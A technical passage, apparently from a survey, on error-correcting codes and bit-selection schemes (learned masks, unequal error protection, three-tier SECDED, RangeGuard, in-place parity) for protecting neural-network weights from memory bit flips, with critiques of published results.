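| CLIP, 8-bit, ideal code | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

The standard is slightly looser for two of these figures, 0.047 and 0.054, at which the method protected only most of the weights.

For VDCNN, the baseline needs about eight protected bits per weight, TopBits seven and BitMask three. BitMask's large advantage shows that choosing which bits to protect matters much more here than choosing how many to protect in each layer. The arithmetic on BF16 weights, which have the same exponent format as FP32, also gave three bits, the exponent's 128s, 8s and 4s. But three is an average for VDCNN, and the learned masks give less protection to two wide layers that hold 60% of the weights.

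BitMask needed more redundancy than TopBits for CLIP, although it could have chosen the same masks. Peng and colleagues report that the search converged poorly on this network, which they attribute to the number of layers, an inefficient learning algorithm and BitMask's lack of a built-in preference for the leading bits. BitMask took many rounds of training to learn that those bits matter, even when it started from the baseline.

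They also tested CLIP with its image encoder on a device with a bit error rate of 1% and its text encoder on one with a rate of $10^{-6}$. With 8-bit weights, learned selection reduced the redundancy from 0.054 to 0.032 with the ideal code and from 0.155 to 0.103 with a BCH code.

In FP32, the search moved protection to the noisier device only when the budget was tight. At a redundancy of 0.019, it protected an average of 11 bits per weight in the image encoder. At 0.024, it protected only eight, because the baseline already preserved full accuracy and the search never moved away from it.

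Using the same BCH code on both devices wastes check bits. At a BER of $10^{-6}$, only about one in 120 codewords of 8,191 bits contains an error. A BCH code with 26 check bits can correct two flips in a codeword of that length, so it would be ample for the text encoder. The code designed for a BER of 1% uses more than 1,400 check bits there. A bit mask cannot specify which code to use, because it only turns protection on or off.

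### Reusing masks on another network

Searching for masks would take less computation per network if the same masks also worked for other networks. Peng and colleagues trained one VDCNN to sort English news into four topics and another to sort Chinese news into five, then swapped their masks. Over 16 combinations of method, format, dataset and code, accuracy with the other network's masks was 1.16% lower on average than with the network's own. The worst loss was 3.61%, from 95.78% to 92.32%.

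In that worst case, the borrowed masks had a redundancy of 0.0265, compared with 0.0492 for the network's own masks, so they protected about half as many bits. The loss may have come from protecting fewer bits rather than from choosing them poorly.

The FP32 BitMask test was fairly easy to pass. With the ideal code, both networks' masks had a redundancy of 0.0218, or about eight protected bits per weight. That is 2.7 times the 0.008 BitMask needed for VDCNN, so a borrowed mask could protect many unimportant bits and still cover the important ones.

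Peng and colleagues attribute the transfer to similarity between the two sets of masks. As evidence, they report an average normalised Hamming distance of 0.69 between these FP32 masks, with individual layers ranging from 0.53 to 0.81. Taken literally, this figure contradicts the claimed similarity, because normalised Hamming distance is the share of positions in which two masks differ. At 0.69, the masks would differ in about 22 of 32 positions, while masks drawn by coin toss would differ in only 16 on average.

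The reported values are probably the shares of positions that match, mislabeled as distances. They are too large to be distances. The number of positions where two masks differ can't exceed their combined number of 1s. At a redundancy of 0.0218, each network protects 7.9 bits per weight on average, so the average difference, weighted by layer size, can be at most 15.9 of 32 positions, or 0.50. But the lowest value for any layer is 0.53.

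On that reading, the masks match in 69% of positions, which is still weak evidence of similarity because two unrelated masks that each protect a quarter of the bits would match in 62.5%, mostly by leaving the same bits unprotected. Two masks that each protect eight bits and differ in ten positions share three protected bits. If those three include the dangerous exponent bits, the masks could transfer well even if most of the other bits they protect are chosen almost arbitrarily.

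Both networks also have the same architecture and do the same kind of task. The results support reusing masks after retraining on new data, but not reusing them on a different architecture.

### A separate search for each layer

In *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Protect Deep Neural Networks from Soft Errors*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) shrink the problem by searching one layer at a time. Their program starts with an empty mask, changes its bits and injects errors into that layer. The reward rises with accuracy and falls with the number of protected bits. The trained program is then the starting point for the other layers. For each one, it also gets a rough target of two or three protected bits per weight, based on how fragile the layer was in earlier fault injection.

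The search is still slow. For an INT8 ResNet-18 on a mid-range gaming GPU, reusing the trained program cut the total time from 7.5 days to 4.2 days.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 and a small digit classifier when their most critical layers have errors at a bit error rate of 20%. The overhead figures use the study's own formula, so they are not comparable with the redundancies above.

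| Protection | Overhead | Digit classifier | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.6% | 32.9% |
| Hamming code | 75% | 93.9% | 71.0% |
| Most significant bits | 56% | 90.4% | 66.6% |
| Top-k | 50–51% | 86.6% | 71.1% |
| Learned masks | 50–51% | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| No errors | – | 98.9% | 89.6% |

The learned masks did best, but two of the baselines are weak. Top-k protects the same number of bits as the learned masks, in the positions where faults occur most often. Random flips are equally likely at every position, so this is little better than choosing positions at random. The Hamming code's 75% overhead matches a code with four data bits and three check bits, which can correct only one flip per codeword. At this BER, 42% of codewords would have more than one flip if flips are independent.

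One of the learned masks also looks far from optimal. For the second layer of the digit classifier, the search produced 10010100, which protects the top bit and the bits worth 16 and 4 steps but not those worth 64 and 32. Protecting the top three bits instead would need the same number of check bits and cut the expected squared error to a fifteenth. Each round of the search ends as soon as a mask meets the accuracy requirement, so it can stop before testing a better one.

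### Probe each layer once

*SANAI* uses a rule for image classifiers that needs much less computation. It flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time to rank the layers by fragility, then protects the most fragile first, up to a chosen share of the weights, called the coverage. Within each selected layer, it protects a fixed number of leading bits per weight, usually three or four of the eight. For the largest classifier tested, with 86 million weights, the procedure took a few minutes on four workstation GPUs, most of it spent on the bit-flip tests.

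The main accuracy tests, like the language-model tests, put errors only in the protected layers. One further test, on an INT8 ResNet-18, also corrupted the unprotected layers that hold the hidden check bits. With 19% coverage, accuracy was 93.9% at a BER of 6% and 89.3% at 12%, compared with 95.1% without errors and about 10% without protection. This is good evidence for the rule, but for only one network.

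The rule does not determine how much coverage is enough. *SANAI* uses about 20% for small images and 40% for a harder task with 1,000 classes. The coverage needed can also depend on how the weights were quantised, even for the same network and task. With one quantisation method, ResNet-18 kept 93.1% accuracy at a BER of 12% with 19% coverage. With another, its accuracy fell to 27.4% at similar coverage, and it needed 37% coverage to reach 85.8%.

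A more basic weakness is that the rule ranks layers by total damage and ignores how many check bits each layer needs. In the three-layer example, C comes first because it causes the most damage when exposed, 12.5 points. But C holds 70% of the weights, so it does not fit within a coverage limit of 30%. The published rule then stops and protects nothing, although A and B together would fit exactly. Ranking layers by loss per weight fixes this without extra tests. The correction may seldom matter in practice, because *SANAI* found that the fragile layers were usually small.

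The probes should use the BER expected from the memory and, in FP32, leave out the 128s bit, which would otherwise give almost every layer the same score. Single-layer probes still miss how errors in different layers combine. To account for this, a designer can start with every layer protected and remove protection from one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that loses the least accuracy per check bit saved while the layers already unprotected stay corrupted. This takes at most 231 tests for the 21 layers of ResNet-18, and 25,200 for the 224 large weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. Starting from full protection also avoids getting stuck because no single layer seems worth protecting.

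### When a learned search earns its cost

The search is worth running only if it saves enough memory. For ResNet-18, lowering the redundancy from 0.04525 to 0.03879 saves about 0.3 megabytes of check bits in a 47-megabyte network. That could be worthwhile for a manufacturer that stores one fixed network in millions of devices, because it runs the search only once. The search is much harder to justify for a network that developers retrain every month, unless the old masks still work after retraining.

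The BER also limits how much memory any search can save. At a BER of 1%, each protected bit needs about 0.2 check bits, so leaving bits unprotected saves a lot of memory. At $10^{-6}$, long codewords could protect every bit with a redundancy of about 0.003, and a better selection would save almost nothing. Hardware that uses short codewords needs more check bits per protected bit even at low error rates, so selection can still be useful.

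Learned search is most promising for floating-point networks with a few dozen layers or fewer, where the best bits to protect are not simply the leading ones. It helps less with integer weights, because the bits' order of importance is already known and the designer only has to decide how many to protect in each layer. It also works poorly for very deep networks, at least with the algorithms tested so far, which struggled with CLIP's 125 layers.

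None of the three reinforcement-learning studies compares its masks with masks built from layer probes and arithmetic on the number format. A designer can build these probe-based masks in minutes or hours, then use them as the starting point for a learned search and as the baseline it must beat at the same redundancy.

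## Build a code with more than one level of protection

A bit mask turns protection on or off, so every protected bit gets the same code. But protected bits can differ greatly in importance, as the sign bit and the exponent's 128s bit do. A designer can vary the protection by giving each group of bits its own code, or by using a single code that corrects more errors for some data bits than for others.

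### A separate code for each class

The simplest construction sorts the bits into classes and gives each class its own code. If class $i$ holds a share $f_i$ of all the data bits, and its code adds $\rho_i$ check bits per data bit, the redundancy is

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,\rho_i$$

The rate, which is the share of stored bits that carry data, is $1/(1+r)$.

Suppose that a designer divides BF16 weights into three classes and uses codewords with 64 data bits.

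| Class | Bits per weight | Code | Check bits per 64 data bits | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent's 128s, 8s and 4s bits | 3 | BCH, corrects two flips | 14 | 0.041 |
| Sign and other exponent bits | 6 | SECDED | 8 | 0.047 |
| Fraction | 7 | None | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **16** | | | **0.088** |

The rate is 0.92. Uniform SECDED would have a redundancy of 0.125, and correcting two flips everywhere would raise it to 0.219. At a BER of $10^{-4}$, the probability that a codeword has more flips than it can correct is about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for SECDED and $7.6 \times 10^{-8}$ for BCH. The codeword that protects the three most dangerous bits is therefore over 300 times less likely to exceed its correction limit than under uniform SECDED, with less redundancy, but the fraction bits have no protection.

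These figures depend on filling 64-bit codewords, which for the top class means gathering bits from 22 weights. Hardware that reads 128 bits at a time gets only eight BF16 weights, with 24 bits in the top class and 48 in the middle one. A BCH code that corrects two flips in the 24 top-class bits needs 12 check bits, and SECDED for the other 48 needs seven, for a total of 19. A single BCH code that corrects two flips anywhere in the 128 data bits needs only 16. The split still protects the top class better, because its codeword has 36 bits that can flip instead of 144. But it uses three more check bits than the uniform code and leaves the 56 fraction bits unprotected.

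Mubarik and colleagues describe a related design that Tang and Park published in 2016 for memory inside digital signal processors. It combines BCH codes with repetition codes, which store several copies of a bit and take a majority vote, so that the high-order bits of a number get more protection than the low-order ones. A simple version would put three copies of each important bit into a BCH codeword. If the BCH decoder left one copy wrong, the majority vote would still give the correct bit. Mubarik and colleagues object that the design needs two passes of encoding and decoding. They also call its boundary between high and low bits arbitrary, because it is not based on measurements of how errors affect the application.

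### One code that favours some bits

Masnick and Wolf (1967) argue in *On Linear Unequal Error Protection Codes* that a single code is usually more efficient than a separate code for each class, and it needs only one encoder and one decoder. They give each bit of the codeword a protection level. The decoder recovers a bit with level 2 whenever the codeword has at most two errors, even if it gets other bits wrong.

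One of their constructions starts from the Hamming code with four data bits and three check bits, and adds two more check bits that are both copies of one chosen data bit. The chosen bit can then be recovered after any two errors, and the other three data bits after any one. The codeword has nine bits, whereas a code that corrected any two errors in all four data bits would need at least 11.

Ordinary full-length BCH codes cannot protect some bits more than others. They are cyclic, meaning that moving the last bit of a codeword to the front gives another codeword, and Masnick and Wolf prove that a cyclic code protects every position equally. Shortening the code removes this symmetry. Their example of a shortened code, with five data bits and six check bits, corrects any one error, and any two errors if one of them is in a particular bit.

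The modern way to measure unequal protection comes from Dunning and Robbins (1978), in *Optimal Encodings of Linear Block Codes for Unequal Error Protection*. For each message bit $i$, they find the two most similar codewords whose messages differ in that bit. The number of positions in which these codewords differ is the bit's separation:

$$s_i = \min\{\,d(c, c') : m_i \neq m'_i\,\}$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are the codewords for messages $m$ and $m'$, and $d$ counts the positions where they differ. The list $(s_1, \dots, s_k)$ is called the separation vector. Its smallest entry is the code's ordinary minimum distance, which limits the protection of the message as a whole.

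If at most $t$ bits flip and $2t < s_i$, a decoder that chooses the nearest codeword always recovers bit $i$. The proof is short:

1. The correct codeword $c$ is at most $t$ flips away from what the decoder reads.
2. The decoder chooses the nearest codeword $c'$, so $c'$ is also at most $t$ flips away.
3. Therefore $c$ and $c'$ differ in at most $2t$ positions, which is fewer than $s_i$.
4. Two codewords whose messages differ in bit $i$ would differ in at least $s_i$ positions, so the messages for $c$ and $c'$ must agree in bit $i$.

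The protection level of bit $i$ is thus $\lfloor (s_i - 1)/2 \rfloor$. Dunning and Robbins show that this is exact, because there is always some pattern with one more error that the decoder gets wrong. By a similar argument, the decoder can correct $t$ errors in bit $i$ and detect up to $d$ if $t + d < s_i$. SECDED has a separation of 4 for every bit, so it corrects one error and detects two.

### A seven-bit example

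A linear code can be described by a generator matrix with one row for each message bit. To encode a message, the encoder adds the rows for the message bits that are 1, position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. The rows 1111100 and 0000111 give four codewords, one for each two-bit message.

| Message | Codeword | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000000 | 0 |
| 10 | 1111100 | 5 |
| 01 | 0000111 | 3 |
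| 11 | 1111011 | 6 |

In a linear code, the separation of a message bit is the smallest number of 1s in any codeword whose message has a 1 in that place. Here it is 5 for the first bit (the smaller of 5 and 6) and 3 for the second (the smaller of 3 and 6). The separation vector is therefore (5, 3), so the code can recover the first bit despite up to two errors in the codeword, and the second despite one.

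Suppose the message is 10 and the last two bits of its codeword flip, so the decoder reads 1111111. This is two flips from the correct codeword but only one from 1111011, so the decoder chooses message 11. It has flipped a correct bit in position 5 and got the second message bit wrong, but the first message bit is still right, as the separation guarantees.

Two repetition codes with the same protection levels would need eight bits, five copies of the first message bit and three of the second. A code that corrects two errors for both message bits would also need eight. The seven-bit code uses one fewer because position 5 protects both message bits by holding a 1 when they differ.

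The saving leaves the first bit slightly less protected. Both designs are guaranteed to correct the same number of errors, but the shared code can fail on some patterns of three errors that five separate copies would survive. At a BER of 1%, the first bit comes out wrong about 16 times in a million with the shared code, compared with ten in a million with five copies.

Protection also depends on which message each codeword stands for. If the rows are 1111100 and 1111011, the encoder produces the same four codewords, but 0000111 now stands for message 11. Both separations are then 3, so the first bit loses its extra protection. Dunning and Robbins prove that every linear code has an assignment that makes all the separations as large as possible at once. To find it, the designer builds the generator matrix row by row, each time choosing the codeword with the fewest 1s that is not a sum of rows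 already chosen. For this code, the method gives 0000111 and then 1111100, the original pair in reverse order.

### The limits, and when short blocks win

The limit that Borade and colleagues proved for favoured bits applies near the highest possible rate, so it is less of an obstacle for memory than it may seem. At a BER of $10^{-4}$, reliable storage needs a theoretical minimum of about 0.0015 check bits per data bit. SECDED on 64-bit words uses 0.125, far more than this minimum. The limit matters more at a BER of 1%, where even an ideal code needs 0.088.

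Borade and colleagues also show that it is easier to give extra protection to a whole message than to a single bit. For instance, a satellite link may have one emergency message that the receiver must not miss. Even at the highest rate, the chance of missing it can fall exponentially as the code gets longer. A single special bit can be protected equally well if the receiver can report back to the sender and the length of the code can vary. A decoder reading weights from memory usually has no sender to report back to, so the stricter result for a single bit without feedback applies.

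Ninkovic, Vukobratovic and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-Based Unequal Error Protection Codes*, trained neural networks to learn the code. The networks sent four bits as seven real numbers over a noisy channel, and a coefficient in the training loss set how much protection the first two bits got relative to the last two. Because the codewords are made of real numbers rather than bits, they would not suit ordinary digital memory. But one of the paper's definitions of success fits floating-point weights well. It counts the second group of bits as correct only if the first group is also correct, and the fraction of a floating-point number is similarly of little use if the exponent is wrong.

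Even with good codes available, the designer still has to decide whether to combine classes or keep them apart. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Error Protection for Digital Semantic Communication with Channel Coding*, study this for images that a neural network compresses into bits and sends by radio. They use a standard approximation for the number of symbols $n$ needed to send $k$ bits:

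$$\frac{k}{n} \approx C - \sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\;\frac{Q^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\ln 2}$$

$C$ is the channel's capacity, $V$ measures how variable the noise is, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that decoding fails. $Q^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The second term is the penalty for a short block, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. It is therefore always better to merge two blocks that require the same reliability. If their requirements differ, merging forces the less important block to meet the stricter standard, and at some point this adds more redundancy than the longer block saves.

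For example, take two blocks of 100 bits, and let the signal be as strong as the noise, so that $C = 1$ and $V = 0.75$. The first block may fail only once in a billion times. The formula gives these total lengths:

| Failure rate allowed for the second block | Two codes | One code for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 367 | 338 |
| 1.9% | 338 | 338 |
| 10% | 325 | 338 |

Separate codes are better only if the second block can be allowed to fail about one time in 50. The threshold would be different for memory, but the example suggests that a second code is rarely worthwhile for bits that need only slightly less protection. In memory with a BER of $10^{-4}$, 100 uncoded bits contain an error only 1% of the time, so a class that tolerates failures that often may not need a code.

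In the image tests, the amount of protection the bits needed differed by several orders of magnitude, and short blocks with different code strengths gave better pictures than uniform protection of the same total length. They also did better than giving each bit its own number of repetitions, and used fewer bits. Ranking the bits by importance was essential. On small colour photographs, Kim and colleagues measured an image similarity of 42.2 decibels when the most important bits got the most protection, 29.3 when they assigned the bits in random order, and 20.0 when they reversed the order. However, they trained the encoder together with the error tolerance of each bit, so it could concentrate the important information in a few well-protected bits, whereas a designer protecting an existing network has to use the bits as they are.

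### Three tiers in one parity-check matrix

The three-tier code by Mubarik and colleagues puts every protected bit in one short codeword. They designed it for activations and running sums, but it works for any floating-point numbers.

The code's parity-check matrix has one row for each check and one column for each bit of the codeword. A 1 means that the row's check covers the column's bit. If one bit flips, the syndrome equals that bit's column, which lets the decoder find the error. If two bits flip, the syndrome is the sum of their columns, again with 1 + 1 = 0.

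The usual SECDED design uses only columns with an odd number of 1s. The sum of two such columns always has an even number of 1s, because 1s cancel in pairs. A nonzero syndrome with an even number of 1s therefore matches no column and means that at least two bits have flipped. This design leaves every column with an even number of 1s unused.

Mubarik and colleagues put them to work:

- The top tier is the sign and exponent, whose bits get odd columns.
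- The middle tier is the upper fraction bits, which get even columns.
- The bottom tier is the lowest fraction bits, which get no column and no protection.

A decoder can tell from the syndrome whether a single error is in the top or middle tier. With $r$ check bits, there are $2^{r-1}$ odd columns, but the check bits take the $r$ columns with a single 1. That leaves $2^{r-1} - r$ odd columns and $2^{r-1} - 1$ even columns for data. Seven check bits leave 57 odd and 63 even columns, and eight leave 120 and 127.

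The demand depends on the format and on how many fraction bits go unprotected. With the limits from their fault injections (four low bits for BF16, six for FP16 and 15 for FP32), a block of 128 data bits needs the following columns:

| Format | Numbers per block | Top tier | Middle tier | Both tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 72 | 24 | 96 |
| FP16 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| FP32 | 4 | 36 | 32 | 68 |

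BF16 does not fit with seven check bits, because its top tier alone needs 72 odd columns and only 57 are available. It fits easily with eight. The published count for BF16's middle tier is 16 rather than 24, which corresponds to leaving five fraction bits unprotected, one more than was safe for every model in the paper's tests.

With eight check bits, though, all 96 protected BF16 bits would fit in the 120 odd-weight columns, so an ordinary SECDED code could detect every double error among them without an extra check bit. Splitting the two tiers between odd-weight and even-weight columns does save a check bit in FP16 and FP32, where the tiers together need more than the 57 odd-weight columns that seven check bits provide. But Mubarik and colleagues use eight check bits on any hardware that supports BF16, which removes that saving. They propose adding a check bit to restore double-error detection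 for safety-critical uses, but by this count eight are already enough.

### What two errors do to the three-tier code

Using the even columns makes double errors ambiguous. For example, a small code with four check bits might give two exponent bits the columns 0111 and 1011, and a fraction bit the column 1100. If both exponent bits flip, the syndrome is 0111 + 1011 = 1100, so the decoder flips the correct fraction bit and leaves both exponent errors in place. If the first exponent bit and the fraction bit flip, the syndrome is 0111 + 1100 = 1011, so the decoder flips the second exponent bit, which was correct.

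The same rules apply to the full-size code. The last column of the table below gives the approximate chance that the decoder flips a correct data bit in the BF16 version with eight check bits and 24 middle-tier bits, if the designer assigns the code's columns at random.

| Bits that flip | Syndrome | Healthy bit at risk | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in the top tier | Even | Upper fraction | 19% |
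| Two in the middle tier | Even | Upper fraction | 18% |
| One in each | Odd | Sign or exponent | 56% |

In most of the remaining cases, the syndrome matches no column, so the decoder detects the error. The syndrome can also match the column of a check bit, and the decoder then flips that check bit and leaves both data errors uncorrected.

Mubarik and colleagues argue that "even rare miscorrections land in Tier 2 fraction bits", where they do little harm. That is true of the first two patterns but not of the third, in which one bit from each tier flips. If every bit is equally likely to flip, this third pattern makes up 38% of the double errors among the 96 protected data bits. A double error in a middle-tier bit and a check bit also gives an odd syndrome, so it too can damage an exponent.

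Even the first pattern is worse than the claim suggests. The decoder wrongly changes only a fraction bit, but the two flipped sign or exponent bits remain wrong, and the system treats the block as repaired. Ordinary SECDED would have reported the error, so the system could have set the affected weights to zero or fetched them again.

Their own results show that such errors occur. In the harsher of two tests on Llama-3 8B, they recorded one top-tier miscorrection out of 145,748 cases, and perplexity hardly changed. But an exponent flip can have almost no effect or destroy the output, so a single case cannot establish that these errors are harmless. Programming scores fell noticeably in their separate tests with double errors, which also counts against the errors being harmless.

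The problem is greatest when the fraction bits are stored in low-voltage memory. For an 8-megabyte memory in which those bits have a BER of $10^{-4}$, Mubarik and colleagues estimate 127 miscorrections between tiers per billion hours, or one every 900 years. They again treat these as harmless fraction errors, but the most likely cause is a rare radiation error in a sign or exponent bit, in a block that already has a wrong fraction bit. A rough calculation with their rates gives about 90 such pairs per billion hours, close to their total. These are mixed pairs, so more than half should damage a second sign or exponent bit. The rate is negligible for a single device, but an operator with 100,000 such memories would see one event every three or four days.

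The three-tier design has one advantage over ordinary SECDED. Errors confined to the fraction can never make the decoder change an exponent, because the columns of the middle-tier bits add up to an even syndrome however many of them flip. In ordinary SECDED, three fraction errors give an odd syndrome, which could make the decoder change an exponent. But at a BER of $10^{-4}$, only about two blocks in a billion would have three wrong bits among those 24, so this is a weak reason to give up detecting double errors.

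### Bounding the error instead of restoring every bit

The codes described so far restore the original bits when they succeed. RangeGuard, by Ko and colleagues, ensures only that a damaged number ends up roughly the right size. It uses the 16 check bits that GPU memory already provides for every 256 data bits.

The scheme divides all possible values into a few ranges and gives each range a short label. For a block of eight FP32 numbers, it works as follows:

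1. When the processor writes the block, the encoder finds the four-bit label of each number. A Reed–Solomon code turns the eight labels into four check symbols of four bits each.
2. The memory stores the numbers and the check symbols but not the labels.
3. When the processor reads the block, the decoder works out the labels again from the numbers, some of which may now be wrong.
4. The code corrects up to two wrong labels. The decoder replaces each number whose label was wrong with a typical value from the correct range.

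An error that leaves a number in its range does not change the label, so the code leaves it uncorrected and uses none of its correction capacity. The code can handle two completely corrupted 32-bit numbers, plus any number of small errors in the other six. Correcting a four-bit label takes eight check bits, an eighth of what exactly correcting a 32-bit fault can take.

A second version allows finer ranges because it uses eight-bit labels and corrects one label instead of two. Each pair of BF16 numbers shares a label, so each number has 16 ranges in this version and four in the version that corrects two labels.

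The choice of ranges decides how good the repair is. Ko and colleagues give this example for BF16:

| Exponent field | Size of the number | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0–127 | Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 128 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 129 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 130–255 | 8 or more | 8 |

They built this table for values with a standard deviation of 4, and it would work poorly for typical weights. Almost all weights are below 2, where the exponent's 128s bit is 0, so a flip in any other bit leaves them in the first range. If the 128s bit of 0.0107 flips, the decoder detects the error and substitutes 0.5, about 47 times the correct value. Flipping the bit back would have restored the weight exactly. If the 4s bit flips instead, the weight becomes 0.172 and the decoder does nothing. The decoder also misses sign errors because the table uses only the exponent.

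A table fitted to the weights does much better. For normally distributed values, Ko and colleagues calculate that the best four ranges have boundaries at zero and at 0.82 standard deviations on either side. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the weight 0.0107 falls in the range from 0 to 0.0164, whose typical value is 0.0076. The repair would be off by 0.003, and the decoder would also catch the change to 0.172. But these boundaries do not line up with the exponent, so checking them takes more complex hardware.

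RangeGuard was tested on BF16 weights and activations against a mixture of single-bit flips, adjacent double-bit flips and faults covering 16 or 32 bits, with 100 runs per setting.

| Model | BER at which accuracy drops without protection | BER up to which RangeGuard keeps accuracy near normal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

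The version with finer ranges did better on ResNet-50 and Llama-3.2-1B, and the version that corrects two labels did better on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell sharply when the table assumed a standard deviation that was much too large or too small. But a single table with 16 ranges was good enough at a BER of $10^{-5}$, and a separate table for each tensor was not worth the extra hardware.

In simulations of individual faults, the two-label version kept the damage within bounds for every combination of two faults, including a single flip together with a 32-bit fault. The one-label version kept the damage within bounds in 75% of cases with that combination and detected nearly all the others. A simulated version of current stacked memory with its own error correction could repair 16-bit faults exactly, but it repaired only 0.003% of 32-bit faults and detected nearly all the rest. RangeGuard detected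 99.998% of faults that corrupted the entire block.

Reading from memory takes one clock cycle longer. In a simulated GPU running 11 general computing programs, the extra cycle reduced speed by 0.008% on average and by less than 0.05% in the worst case. The memory controller can use different tables for different data and can switch to an ordinary code for data that must stay exact.

That option matters because RangeGuard does not correct errors exactly. With the same 16 check bits, SECDED would repair any single flip in the block, while RangeGuard leaves it in place or replaces the number with an approximation. SECDED is better for memory whose errors are mostly isolated flips. RangeGuard is worth considering when one fault often corrupts many neighbouring bits, as in stacked GPU memory.

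## Store the check bits inside the weights

RangeGuard keeps its check bits in space that GPU memory already reserves for them. Many smaller chips have no such space, but the weights themselves can provide it. Since the low-order bits of a weight hardly matter, a designer can overwrite them with check bits that protect the high-order bits, without using more memory.

Storing check bits inside the weights can reduce their precision. If a scheme uses the lowest $B$ bits of an integer weight for check bits, the encoder has to change the weight to the nearest value that ends in the right bits, which can be up to $2^{B-1}$ steps away. With one bit the change is at most one step, but with five bits it can reach 16. Some weights contain bits that the decoder can work out from the rest of the weight, and overwriting those loses no information.

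### One parity bit per weight

*Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (Qin, Sun and Vucinic, 2017) uses one bit of each 16-bit weight as a parity bit, which makes the total number of 1s even. The other fifteen bits store the weight as an integer on an evenly spaced scale from the network's smallest weight to its largest, so flipping the top bit moves the weight by half the range.

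For example, the value 100000010110100 contains five 1s, so its parity bit is 1. If the top bit flips in memory, the decoder counts five 1s in the 16 bits. The odd count reveals an error but not its position, so the decoder replaces the whole weight with zero, which Qin and colleagues call weight nulling. Zero is a reasonable guess because most trained weights are close to it.

The method needs no retraining. Rounding a digit classifier's weights to 16 bits lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and 15 bits can still represent 32,768 levels. The table gives the highest bit error rate (BER) at which average accuracy stayed at or above 95% of its normal value.

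| Task | Without the parity bit | With weight nulling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Small colour photographs, ten classes | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.000001 | 0.00025 |
| Film reviews, errors in the LSTM layer | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Film reviews, errors in the word-embedding layer | 0.012 | 0.023 |

At a BER of 0.021, about a quarter of the digit classifier's weights have an odd number of flips and are set to zero, yet the network keeps 95% of its accuracy. Another 4% have an even number of flips, which the parity bit cannot detect. Faults that hit many bits at once are a greater problem, because half of the faults affecting up to 16 neighbouring bits went undetected in simulations by Ko and colleagues.

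Weight nulling also deletes weights that are almost right, because the parity bit covers the low bits, where errors do little harm, as well as the high ones. A parity bit that covered only the top seven bits would be a simple form of UEP. At the same BER of 0.021, it would delete about 15% of the weights instead of 25%, and each flip in the uncovered bits would change a weight by at most 1/256 of the range.

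### The redundant bit of a small weight

*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) showed how to fit a full SECDED code into INT8 weights without losing any low-order bits. In two's complement, the top two bits of any number from −64 to 63 are equal, so the encoder can replace the second bit with a check bit $c$. For example, it stores 19 (00010011) as 0$c$010011. After correcting any error, the decoder copies the sign bit back into the second position.

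A block of eight weights has 64 bits. If seven of the weights are small, their second bits can hold seven check bits, which is exactly enough for SECDED on the remaining 57 data bits. The eighth weight holds no check bit, so it can have any value.

In the nine image classifiers that Guan and colleagues examined, at least 99.7% of the INT8 weights had magnitudes below 64. But the larger weights can appear anywhere, and the decoder would need their locations. The researchers therefore retrain the network so that large weights occur only in the eighth position of each block. After every training step, they reset any weight in the first seven positions that is below −64 to −64, and any that is above 63 to 63.

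After retraining, the largest reported accuracy loss was 0.01 percentage points, in VGG16, which needed 20 passes through the training data. The accuracy of SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, fell to 11.5% after the first adjustment but recovered to 57.1% in about four passes, slightly above its original 57.0%.

The next table gives the drop in accuracy at a BER of $10^{-3}$, averaged over ten runs.

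| Protection | Extra memory | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21.9% | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Parity bit per weight, zeroing | 12.5% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 8.2% |
| SECDED, separate check bits | 12.5% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| SECDED, in place | 0% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 5.2% |

The in-place code matched ordinary SECDED, as expected, because both correct one flip per block. At a fault rate of $10^{-4}$, the largest drop with the in-place code was 0.37%. The reported drops cannot all be percentage points of accuracy, because ResNet-18 started at only 69% and SqueezeNet at 57%. They may be percentages of the original accuracy, but the comparison between methods holds either way.

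This protection is uniform because the code covers every informative bit equally, but storing the check bits inside the weights takes less extra memory. Zeroing damaged weights did nearly as well as the code on VGG16, the largest of the three networks, but clearly worse on the smaller two.

*Repair Brain Damage* (Cho, Jin and Xu, 2026) replaces check bits with linear equations that the weights must satisfy. For example, four weights might have to satisfy $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 = 0$ and $w_1 + 2w_2 + 3w_3 + 4w_4 = 0$. If the third weight changes by 0.5, the two sums become 0.5 and 1.5. Their ratio, 3, identifies the damaged weight, and the first sum gives the size of the error. The full method uses linear programming to search for a small set of wrong weights that would explain the broken equations. It adds no parameters and, according to Cho and colleagues, does not reduce classification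 accuracy. However, each equation restricts the values the weights can take, just as a check bit would.

### Correcting more flips without retraining

*Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* (Lee and Yang, 2022) makes room for a stronger code without retraining. According to Ko and colleagues, the method stores each INT8 weight as a sign and a magnitude. If the magnitude is below 32 steps, the bits worth 64 and 32 steps are both 0, so check bits can replace them. For example, 19 becomes 0$cc$10011, where each $c$ is a check bit. Eight weights have up to 16 such positions, enough for the 14 check bits of a code that corrects any two flips in the 64-bit block.

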